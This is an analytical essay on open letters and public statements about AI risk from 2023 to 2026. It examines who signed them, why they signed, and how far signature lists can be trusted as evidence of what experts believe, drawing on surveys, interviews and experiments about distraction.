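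Struckman and Kupiec do not count how many people raised each worry, so their paper cannot show which was most common. Several of its categories, such as misinformation and job losses, were also among the largest in the UCL survey a year later. The paper's emphasis on competition may come partly from Struckman and Kupiec themselves. They blame competition throughout on "Moloch", a monster in an Allen Ginsberg poem that stands for destructive social pressures, but Tegmark was the only signatory who used the name.

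### What they said about their own work

Struckman and Kupiec asked on the forms whether AI would have more positive than negative effects and whether a moratorium was necessary. All their questions about risk concerned AI in general rather than signatories' own research, but some interviewees talked about their own work anyway.

Barto recalled that it was exciting in the early days when a learning system did something unexpected, but then "we did things in the lab, and it wasn't a product". Such surprises no longer seemed so "cool" once the systems were available to the world. He wanted strong regulation of industry that would not inhibit research. Isola would have been more comfortable if AI were being developed only "in a research context", but added that research was difficult to separate from the rest.

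Both were academics who saw more danger in companies' products than in research, though they did not say that their own projects were harmless. A laboratory experiment with no users is usually safer than a product with millions. But companies built some of those products with methods from Barto's field, so his distinction is less reassuring about the later effects of research.

Until four months before the interview, Perilli had represented Ansible, one of the world's largest automation projects, at the software company Red Hat. He said he now felt, for the first time, that technology seriously threatened jobs. He had seen little danger in automation while he was promoting it, but saw a great deal in a newer kind that other companies were building. He could easily be right, since Ansible automates the management of computer systems, while a language model can do many kinds of office work.

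The frankest admission came from Yu-Ting Kuo, who had not signed the letter and had retired as a vice-president of Microsoft in 2021. He said his team was excited when it released facial-recognition software in 2015, and had not considered that governments might use it to harm citizens. "I regret it," he said. Kuo used to argue that technology was neutral and that only its users were good or bad. He now called this "my excuse", and no longer accepted the division of moral labour between people who build a technology and people who use it. He said this after leaving Microsoft, which fits the financial explanation, but he is only one person.

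### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, whose name came first on the letter, has written more about his own research than any other signatory. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he explains that he signed to warn the public. He thought the most likely danger was misuse by people who had bad intentions or were unaware of the consequences. He also wanted governments to fund AI research on health and climate change, which he considered "far less likely to be misused for socially harmful purposes" than general systems like GPT-4.

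Bengio had worked on drug discovery and climate change himself, so this judgement favoured his own research. FLI, however, used a drug-design model as an example of how people could misuse AI. Bengio may still be right about the likelihood of misuse, because anybody can ask a chatbot to write propaganda, but few people could make a dangerous molecule that a model had designed.

In August 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he was reconsidering whether his main research was beneficial or dangerous. For more than two years, he had been developing a way to train large neural networks that might give them the deliberate reasoning they lacked. He had ignored dual use for most of his career because his results seemed so far from human abilities and "the work was only academic". He now thought this had been "wrong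 and short-sighted".

Bengio says researchers seldom reach this point because most want to think of themselves as good people doing something useful, and they look for reassuring arguments when a doubt arises. On The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that it was "more psychologically comfortable" to believe that one's topic was good for humanity. He is describing self-enhancement from a researcher's point of view. But he also describes responding to new evidence. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, and after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it would probably take five to 20 years. Someone who thinks a danger is distant can ignore it without needing to protect their self-image.

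### A pause for somebody else

Few of the people who signed the letter would have had to stop their own work. FLI published a list of about 110 of the most prominent signatories with their affiliations. Three worked at DeepMind, one of the few companies that might have been training a system the pause covered, and one of them had also co-founded FLI. None listed OpenAI as their employer. The list also includes the heads of Stability AI and Conjecture, two smaller AI companies, along with physicists, philosophers and a children's author.

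Some critics regarded the call for a pause as self-serving. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, argues that FLI set the limit at the level OpenAI had already reached, which would give other companies, including many that employed signatories, time to catch up. The charge became more plausible when Musk started an AI company, xAI, within four months of the letter (Fortune, 2023). *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also records accusations that prominent signatories wanted to keep out competitors for financial gain. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, although Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI. Musk also can't have been counting on the extra time if he really expected nobody to pause.

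The letter fits the pattern in which researchers place the danger of AI in other people's systems. University researchers could sign it and warn of an "out-of-control race" without pausing their own projects. But the list of names would look much the same if nobody had considered their own interests. Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 100 train the most powerful models, and 10% of each group sign. Of the 1,000 signatories, 990, or 99%, would have nothing to pause. If those 100 researchers all refused to sign because their own work was at stake, that share would rise only to 100%, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

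To detect a bias, an investigator would have to compare the share of frontier researchers who signed with the share in other groups. But if far fewer frontier researchers signed, the reason might be that they feared for their jobs or believed that less careful rivals would overtake them. A better test would be to offer researchers two versions of the letter, one that paused only the largest models and one that also paused their own research, and ask them to rate the risks of both kinds of work. If they would sign only the first, but outsiders rated the researchers' work as just as risky as the largest models, the researchers would be making an exception for themselves.

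The exemption also has a more innocent explanation. FLI set the threshold to cover only the most powerful models because it thought they were the most dangerous, and most researchers could not afford to train one. Nearly all the signatories saw the letter only after FLI had written it, so they did not choose the threshold.

### How far to trust the answers

Struckman and Kupiec's paper is a student project that had not been peer reviewed, and they acknowledge that its sample is small and biased. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, then nearly all the early signatories at MIT, who were more likely to notice a message from their own university. The sample probably has too many people from MIT, and it leaves out the many thousands who signed later without a personal invitation.

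The response rate was 26%. Suppose 30 of the 37 contributors did not envisage an apocalypse. Among everyone contacted, the share with that view could still be anywhere from 21%, if none of the 106 people who never replied shared it, to 95%, if all of them did. The people who replied may well have been those with the most reservations to explain. They also spoke about a month after the letter was published, when critics had already attacked it as alarmist, so some may have played down their agreement with it.

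Kuo had not signed, but Struckman and Kupiec did not set out to interview people who refused to sign. Without such interviews, it is impossible to tell which beliefs separated signatories from other researchers. If those who refused were as worried as the signatories about misinformation and jobs, those worries can't explain who signed.

The contributors read and approved what the students wrote about them. That makes misquotation unlikely, though it also let them remove anything embarrassing. Vardi and the person who had not read the whole letter evidently let their remarks stand. The few cases in the sample are enough to show that some experts sign letters they largely disagree with, but not how common this was among the thousands of other signatories.

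### One signature for several claims

A signatory can answer only yes or no to a letter that contains many claims. Suppose that a letter makes the four claims below, and that 100 experts sign because each agrees with at least half of them:

| Claim | First 60 experts | Next 30 | Last 10 | Total who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are developing AI too fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| AI will spread a flood of false information | Yes | Yes | No | 90 |
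| People could lose control of AI | No | No | Yes | 10 |
| A six-month pause is the right remedy | No | Yes | Yes | 40 |

Only 10 of the 100 experts on the list fear losing control of AI, and most don't want a six-month pause. A newspaper could still report that 100 experts fear losing control and want the pause. If the "yes" and "no" answers in the second and third rows were swapped, 90 would fear losing control but the published list would be identical, so nobody can infer the experts' beliefs from their names on it.

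Refusing to sign is just as hard to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to warn about AI, did not sign. According to Mollman, Hinton thought the call for a pause made no sense because the research would happen in China if it stopped in the United States. Using signatures to identify who was worried would include Vardi, who rejected nearly every line of the letter, and leave out Hinton.

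Bengio's reasons for supporting the letter changed after he signed it. When he first explained his decision, he emphasised misuse and distanced himself from much of what others had written about long-term risks to humanity. By August he had read more about AI safety and reached the "critically important conclusion" that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

FLI accepted from the start that signatories did not agree with everything in the letter. A broad letter suited its aim, which Koppel described as getting as many people as possible to agree on "some common ground". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the organisers of a later letter, from employees of frontier companies, made signing easier by leaving out the full scope of the existential threats. But when people can sign a letter for many reasons, their signatures are weaker evidence that they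 hold any particular one.

An organiser could easily show how many signatories accept each claim in a letter by letting them tick a box beside the ones they agree with and publishing the totals. Organisers have little reason to do this, since a letter with 1,000 names under every sentence looks more impressive than one with 100 ticks beside its most alarming claim.

### Cited authors who objected

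FLI also relied on researchers who had not signed. It opened the letter by stating that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research", and listed 12 works in a footnote. The first was a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) rejected the letter within days. It agrees with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, which the four researchers had proposed themselves. But it objects that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from present harms, such as the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. It also argues that such talk places responsibility on AI systems instead of the people who build them. The four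 researchers were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed.

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors went too far in claiming that the Future of Life Institute's letter addressed none of the harms they listed. The letter asked about propaganda and warned against leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase they quoted approvingly. However, it did not mention exploited workers or stolen data. Those harms come from existing systems, which a pause on new ones would have left in place.

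Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut objected too, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She had co-written a paper arguing that present-day AI could already worsen threats such as climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she said. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, whose work was also cited in the footnote, stood by the letter.

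Tegmark replied that FLI cited people only to support a particular sentence, not to suggest that they endorsed the letter. That is normal, since scholars often cite people who disagree with their conclusions. But the defence fails for these two papers, because Gebru and colleagues and Dori-Hacohen disputed the sentence FLI had cited them for. Gebru and colleagues regard "human-competitive intelligence" as hype, and Dori-Hacohen argued that the danger does not depend on it. The footnote also includes books by Tegmark himself and by Russell, whom FLI consulted about the letter.

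## Who signs public statements on AI and whose concerns they carry

Since the pause letter, non-profits, companies and company employees have published several more statements about AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, issued its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025. A month later, FLI launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, about AI that would outperform all humans at most intellectual tasks. FLI then published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026.

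Two more letters appeared four days apart in July 2026. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft and other companies defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies asked for help preparing to slow AI development.

| Statement | Organisers | Demand | Main kinds of signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | AI scientists, company leaders, other public figures |
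| Red lines, September 2025 | French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | An international agreement by the end of 2026 on limits for AI | Professors, heads of non-profits, former officials, company employees |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | AI scientists, religious leaders, politicians, celebrities, the general public |
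| Pro-human principles, March 2026 | FLI | 33 principles, from an off-switch for powerful AI to protection for children | Unions, religious groups, campaigners, political commentators |
| Open weights, July 2026 | Microsoft | Avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models | Technology companies and investors |
| Pacing, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards, Encode AI | US support for an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development | Employees of frontier companies |

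Most of these groups want others to change. The unions and campaigners behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration want AI developers to be liable for defects and some executives to face criminal penalties. The companies behind the open-weights letter want governments to widen access to computing power and hold back on restrictions. The employees behind the pacing letter are a partial exception because they warn about systems their own employers are building, but they addressed their request to the US government rather than to their employers.

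### Who writes the text and who gets an invitation

The people who draft a statement decide which concerns others can endorse by signing it. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The declaration has separate principles on children's development, emotional attachment to chatbots and the duties of AI systems that do professional work.

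Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had helped to shape the wording of the pacing letter. The finished text imposes no duties on any company. This does not prove that OpenAI weakened it, since organisers who wanted senior staff to sign had good reason to write a mild text anyway.

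The drafters opened by saying that AI could greatly improve the future but that this was "not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, accused them of "softpedaling". He said that if engineers disagreed as widely about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz also wanted a stronger opening, but thinks the drafters said about as much as they could without losing important signatories.

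Organisers also choose whom to ask. In January 2026, FLI brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to New Orleans to agree on the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of FLI told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests tended to take over such meetings. FLI had included industry leaders in 2017, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, endorsed its principles for AI research. The absence of company leaders from the 2026 list is therefore no evidence of what they think of the declaration.

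At least 94% of those at the meeting approved each position in the declaration. Organisers can reach agreement more easily among people they have selected, and FLI evidently saw this problem, because it also commissioned a poll of voters. Every principle in the poll had at least 69% support. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the most popular, "Humanity must remain in control of AI", had 83%. Few people would disagree with that statement, and most of those who build AI would agree with it, so the poll is better evidence that the public likes the principles than that it would accept the drawbacks of enforcing them.

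The July letters were even more restrictive about who could sign. Only companies and other organisations could sign the open-weights letter, and only people at frontier companies could sign the pacing letter. University researchers could not sign either one, even if they fully agreed with it, so the number of professors on these lists is not evidence of what professors think.

### How organisers check and arrange the names

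The pause letter received a few false signatures. FLI now says it confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review every published signature. It calls signatories "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed.

These checks are meant to establish who signed, but they miss some mistakes. At least 14 organisations appear twice among the supporters of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The list also wrongly credits Mike Kubzansky, the chief executive of a philanthropic organisation, with the professorship and academy memberships of Moshe Vardi, the computer scientist who disagreed with nearly every line of the pause letter. At least 15 of the individual endorsers work for FLI itself, including one as its web manager.

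Even an accurate total can be misleading. The Pro-Human list counts the American Federation of Teachers and a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence as one organisation each. Anyone could sign the superintelligence statement. Its site has shown 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's list of open letters gives 134,015. The two figures probably come from different dates, but neither measures how many signatories know much about AI.

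Most readers see only the first few names. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* lists the ten that appeared first on the superintelligence statement's front page. Three were the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The other seven included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. This selection shows political breadth, which is useful to a campaign, but it can't be used to estimate the proportions of the full list.

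CAIS labeled each signatory on its 2023 list either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Of the 50 names on the front page, 29 are labeled scientists. The labels don't show who works for whom. Twenty of the 50 gave an AI developer as their employer, and 12 of those 20 are labeled scientists. Hassabis, Dario Amodei and Altman all ran competing AI companies, but Hassabis and Amodei are listed as scientists and Altman as a notable figure.

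Affiliations also change. In 2023, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan appeared on the extinction statement as professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Three years later, they signed the pacing letter as vice-presidents at Meta and Google. A comparison of the two lists would count them as academics in the first and as industry in the second, although they are the same people and may hold the same views. (Song is still a professor at Berkeley, so even the 2026 label leaves something out.)

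The open-weights letter lists companies alphabetically, so the investment firm 1789 Capital comes first and Microsoft is somewhere in the middle. Fortune (2026) still described the companies as a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft.

### The companies behind the open-weights letter

Microsoft began with a few partners. CyberScoop's *Microsoft, tech companies throw weight behind spread of open-source AI* reported more than two dozen companies at publication. Nine days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 235 in *Open letters about AI development*. Microsoft eventually closed the list at more than 270.

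Many of these companies would make money from wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to run them on, while Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the computers. Meta and Mistral have built their own open-weight models. DoorDash, Uber and Pinterest might save money by using them in their products. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst back companies that need affordable AI. The list also includes organisations that have long supported open software, such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

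The companies are not all independent of one another. Microsoft owns GitHub and IBM owns Red Hat, and all four signed. A start-up may also share interests with an investor that signed. The letter therefore represents fewer than 270 separate judgements, though even half that number would be a large part of the industry.

The signatories acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of a model once others have downloaded it. Part of their answer is that closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer, can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them would be dangerous. Both points are reasonable, but a company can at least correct or withdraw a closed model after discovering a fault.

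Anthropic, which did not sign, published its own position three days later. According to Willison, Amodei warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but denied that Anthropic had ever wanted to ban open-weight models. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Microsoft and its partners had defended distillation as a widely used technique, although they too objected to unlawful copying.

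Distillation can help competitors catch up with Anthropic cheaply, so Anthropic's view of the danger fits its commercial interests, as the signatories' view fits theirs. But commercial interests don't explain everything, because OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models and still signed. They may have expected little harm to their business, or not wanted to look hostile to openness when most of the industry had signed.

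### The employees behind the pacing letter

The pacing letter began with 1,134 signatories, according to a copy of the list that a software developer saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, also the source of the counts below). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The remaining 18 or so worked at Microsoft, Amazon and smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. By 2 August, the total had grown to 1,324.

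Anthropic was far more heavily represented than its size would suggest. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who runs the non-profit OpenMined, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The last two columns follow from Trask's figures:

| Company | Signatures | Share of its staff who signed | Share of the three companies' staff | Share of the three companies' signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
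| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | 21% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | 40% | 32% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | 39% | 18% |

The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

Anthropic employed 47% of all the signatories but only 16 of the first 50 on the list, compared with 18 from OpenAI and 11 from Google. The top of the list therefore makes it look as if OpenAI supplied the most names. The 267 anonymous signatories, nearly a quarter of the total, appear much further down. Anonymity let people sign without worrying about their managers or the public, but it also means readers have to trust the organisers about where these people work.

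It would be easy to conclude that Anthropic's staff are the most worried about AI. They may be, since people who worry about AI may prefer to work there. But they also had unusually strong encouragement to sign, because their chief executive and several co-founders had done so, and the company endorsed the letter. (OpenAI endorsed it too.)

The red-lines call gives another reason to doubt that signatures are a good measure of how worried each company's staff are. Its list of *Individual Signatories* includes at least 38 employees of the same three companies among the initial supporters: 26 from Google or Google DeepMind, eight from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Google went from first place to last in ten months, and its staff's level of worry is unlikely to have changed that much. The organisers probably had different contacts, and the two demands may have appealed to different people.

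At least 20 of the initial supporters of the red lines also signed the pacing letter, and a few, such as Victoria Krakovna and Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, had signed the extinction statement as well. Adding up the totals of several statements to show how widespread a concern is therefore counts these people more than once.

### What the employees agreed on

About 96% of staff at the three companies did not sign in the first days. Some surely disagreed with the letter, but others may not have heard of it or may have thought it too weak. Mowshowitz points out that a much higher share of the best-known people signed. The letter is therefore better evidence of what senior researchers think than of opinion across the companies, although recruiters, salespeople and a content producer at Meta also signed.

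Only 70 of the first 1,134 signatories left a public comment, and they did not all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned response was better than a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the companies design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development".

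Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That may be true of most of them, but not of Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". As with the pause letter, people with very different beliefs can sign the same statement.

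The signers were all willing to say in public that their employers' work might get out of control. They were especially concerned about automated research, in which AI systems help to design their successors. Many other researchers worry mainly about how other people use AI. The signers did not necessarily think their own projects were dangerous, since someone who works on safety at OpenAI could sign out of concern about colleagues who make the models more capable.

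Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* presents this as an accusation of bad faith. The accusation has some force against Amodei, who runs a company, but very little against an employee, who could at most resign. Even Amodei could answer, as frontier companies usually do, that rivals would carry on.

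Critics also suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Rules could have that effect, but the signatories did not specify what form the tools for pacing should take, so it is too early to know who would benefit.

It is risky to treat employees' signatures as their company's opinion. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the pacing letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta, Google and OpenAI had all signed the open-weights letter as companies.

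The July letters are partly compatible. A company can release the weights of its ordinary models and still want the option to slow research on the most advanced ones. The letters conflict if open-weight models catch up with the frontier, because then anyone with enough computing power could continue the research. A system for pacing AI would have to deal with that possibility, and neither group of signatories explained how.

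### How much the make-up of a group matters

Many critics of AI statements object that the signatories are too alike. None of these lists records gender or ethnic background, so they can't show how alike the signatories are in those respects. The UCL survey of AI researchers gives some idea of how much such differences might affect people's concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues predicted from earlier feminist sociology that marginalised groups of researchers would have different priorities. In the survey, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 4% of men. Women were also more likely than men to think it important that regulators consider how AI affects different groups.

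If a share *w* of a group are women and everyone else answers as the men did, the percentage who name bias is 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*. Women made up 18% of the UCL sample, which gives a total of about 4.7%. The published figure is 4.5%, and rounding could account for the difference. If half of the group were women, the total would be 6%.

That is an increase of about 1.3 percentage points, or slightly more than a quarter of the original figure. If nothing else changed, bias would move from eighth to fifth on the list of worries. Even in an all-female group, it would reach only 8% and stay behind malicious use, misuse and misinformation. The calculation assumes that the additional women would answer like the women who took part, but women who now avoid AI research because they dislike how the field treats bias might well name it more often.

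Selecting people by their opinions can make a bigger difference. In the same survey, the share who worried most about hype differed fivefold between people who believed AGI is inevitable and people who didn't. People who sign a statement about superintelligence probably take the prospect more seriously than people who don't. An organiser could recruit equal numbers of men and women and still get a group with very unusual views on AGI.

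A statement's subject affects whose concerns it carries even more than the makeup of its signatories does. The words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear in the extinction, superintelligence, open-weights or pacing texts, or in any of the 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Whether women made up 18% or 50% of the signatories, none of them would have been signing a demand to reduce bias. Everyone who signed the extinction statement endorsed a concern that only 3.4% of the UCL respondents named as their greatest.

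People can sign a statement about extinction risk even if other risks worry them more, so a reader who sees several hundred names under one risk and none under another could easily misjudge what researchers worry about most.

### Whether extinction warnings speak for a narrow group

Gebru, Bender and the other "Stochastic Parrots" researchers had complained that FLI's pause letter drew attention away from present harms. The complaint applies more strongly to CAIS's extinction statement, because FLI had at least mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, while CAIS named no harm except extinction. The criticism is both that a narrow group has decided which risks count and that its warnings leave less attention for other harms.

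Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined where such warnings come from in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have formed a community whose members reinforce one another's beliefs through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community a continuing influence on public debate. O'Donovan and colleagues cite this work for the view that AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of immediate and unequally distributed ones.

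The longer list of signatories that CAIS published partly supports this account. It includes leaders of Open Philanthropy and Longview Philanthropy, but it doesn't show that both organizations are closely connected with effective altruism and fund work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz appears only as the head of the software company Asana, although he was also Open Philanthropy's main funder.

Ahmed and colleagues' analysis is a reason to give the number of signatures less weight, even if every signatory is sincere. Agreement among 100 people is quite strong evidence if they reached the conclusion separately, but it is worth little more than one person's opinion if 99 of them heard it from the hundredth. Agreement within a close community falls somewhere in between, because members can check one another's arguments but also tend to share the same mistakes.

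However, many people on the list don't fit the description. They include a former head of the American nuclear regulator, former leaders of Estonia and Nepal, and the climate scientist Alan Robock. Andrew Barto and Phillip Isola also signed, and they were thinking of political manipulation and military use when they backed the pause letter.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had objected to the pause letter, signed the extinction statement. This was consistent with her view that even present-day AI could make nuclear war more likely. CAIS did not specify how AI might cause extinction, so people who rejected FLI's picture of superhuman machines could still sign.

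### Replies to the critics

CAIS named only one danger because, it wrote, people found it difficult to voice concerns about some of the most severe risks, and a short statement could "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion". It also wanted experts who shared the concern to know how many others did. A longer text about bias, jobs and extinction would not have shown them this, because readers could not have told which of the three concerned each signatory.

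That argument was good in May 2023, when a researcher who mentioned extinction might have expected ridicule. It is weaker now that heads of companies and governments discuss the subject openly. Later organisers have mostly collected signatures to demand action instead. In its newsletter, CAIS contrasted its aim of establishing a consensus about risk with FLI's 2025 call for a prohibition.

Defenders can also reply that the coalitions have broadened. CAIS called the signatories of the superintelligence statement the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among them five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. Bloomberg Law named the prince first in its 2025 headline, *Prince Harry,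 Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

Signatures from actors and bishops are a good answer to the charge that only a small community cares about the risks of superintelligent AI. They do less to show that the risks are real, because actors and bishops have no special knowledge of whether people could control a superintelligent machine. But politicians may need to know that their voters support a statement's demand, and a popular actor's signature may be more useful for showing this than another computer scientist's.

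FLI also broadened its subject matter with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which contains principles on monopolies, data rights, addictive products and the labelling of AI-generated content, as well as a ban on racing to superintelligence. Several of these overlap with what Gebru and colleagues had asked for, so a single coalition can evidently campaign on both kinds of harm. But a broader coalition does not automatically represent more concerns. The declaration omits bias, which may be a consequence of the coalition's breadth. Supporters of Bannon and members of the Progressive Democrats of America can agree to protect children, but they might have trouble agreeing on what counts as discrimination.

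Whether AI could cause human extinction does not depend on whether the people warning about it have similar jobs or the same source of funding, so critics who describe only the signatories have not answered the argument. But the organisers published the names because they expected them to impress readers, so they can't reasonably object when critics ask who the signatories are and how they came to sign.

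### Experiments on distraction

Researchers can test whether extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich report three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting result.

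Hoes and Gilardi showed some participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity. Others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different harms. If catastrophic warnings distract people from immediate harms, participants who had read those warnings should have been less worried about immediate harms.

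Headlines about catastrophic AI risks made study participants more worried about those risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate ones. Public concern about one AI danger therefore does not seem to come at the expense of concern about another. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks.

The headlines increased worry about catastrophe, so participants had not simply ignored them. Their failure to reduce the other kind of worry is therefore stronger evidence against distraction. With so many participants, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed a large distraction effect.

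However, they studied reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. They also measured how much people worried, whereas Gebru and colleagues were concerned about what developers, regulators and the public would do. People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but parliamentary committees have limited time and newspapers have limited space, so a minister who believes that both bias and extinction are serious may still have time for only one bill.

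Researchers could look for crowding out of that kind in records rather than in people's answers. They could compare how much parliamentary time, news coverage and research funding went to bias, workers' conditions and extinction before and after May 2023. They would have to allow for the release of ChatGPT six months earlier, which increased interest in almost every risk of AI. Attention to present harms could have grown while its share of the total fell, and the two sides would probably disagree about whether that counted as distraction.
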